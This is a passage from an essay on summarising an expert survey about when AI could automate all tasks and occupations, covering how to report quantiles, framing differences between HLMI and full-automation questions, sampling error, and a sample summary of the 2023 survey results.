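A summary of the survey should give more than one quantile. Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to the year with a 50% chance. Readers tend to treat a single year as a prediction of when something will happen, and giving two dates reminds them that the result is a distribution. In his suggested short version, surveyed experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. He adds that a writer could round these years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything important.

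If even that is too long, he would write that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range covers only 60% of the probability, and a reader could easily take it for near-certainty. Adding "60%" to the sentence would prevent that misreading.

His advice on quantiles is stronger than his case for merging HLMI and FAOL. A merged date makes it harder for readers to pick the result they prefer, but it hides the gap of decades between the dates from two similar questions. That gap is some of the best evidence of how large the shared error may be. A short summary can give both dates, and the full report should also give the results for each framing.

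A report should show disagreement and sampling error separately, with labels that a casual reader can understand. For a question with 1,000 answers, leaving out the bootstrap band, as Adamczewski does, loses little. With 25 answers, the sampling interval is wide enough to change how someone reads the date, so the report should include it, either as a second, clearly different marking on the graph or as a range of years in the text. Plotting all 25 answers would also show the disagreement without any summary.

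A compact report on HLMI from the 2023 round might read as follows. In October 2023, 1,714 AI authors answered the HLMI question. Their average probability reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, with a sampling error of about two years either way for the 2047 date. The 50% date was 17 years away among respondents who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Among those who gave years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Another 774 respondents were asked about the automation of all occupations, and their average probability reached 50% in 2116.
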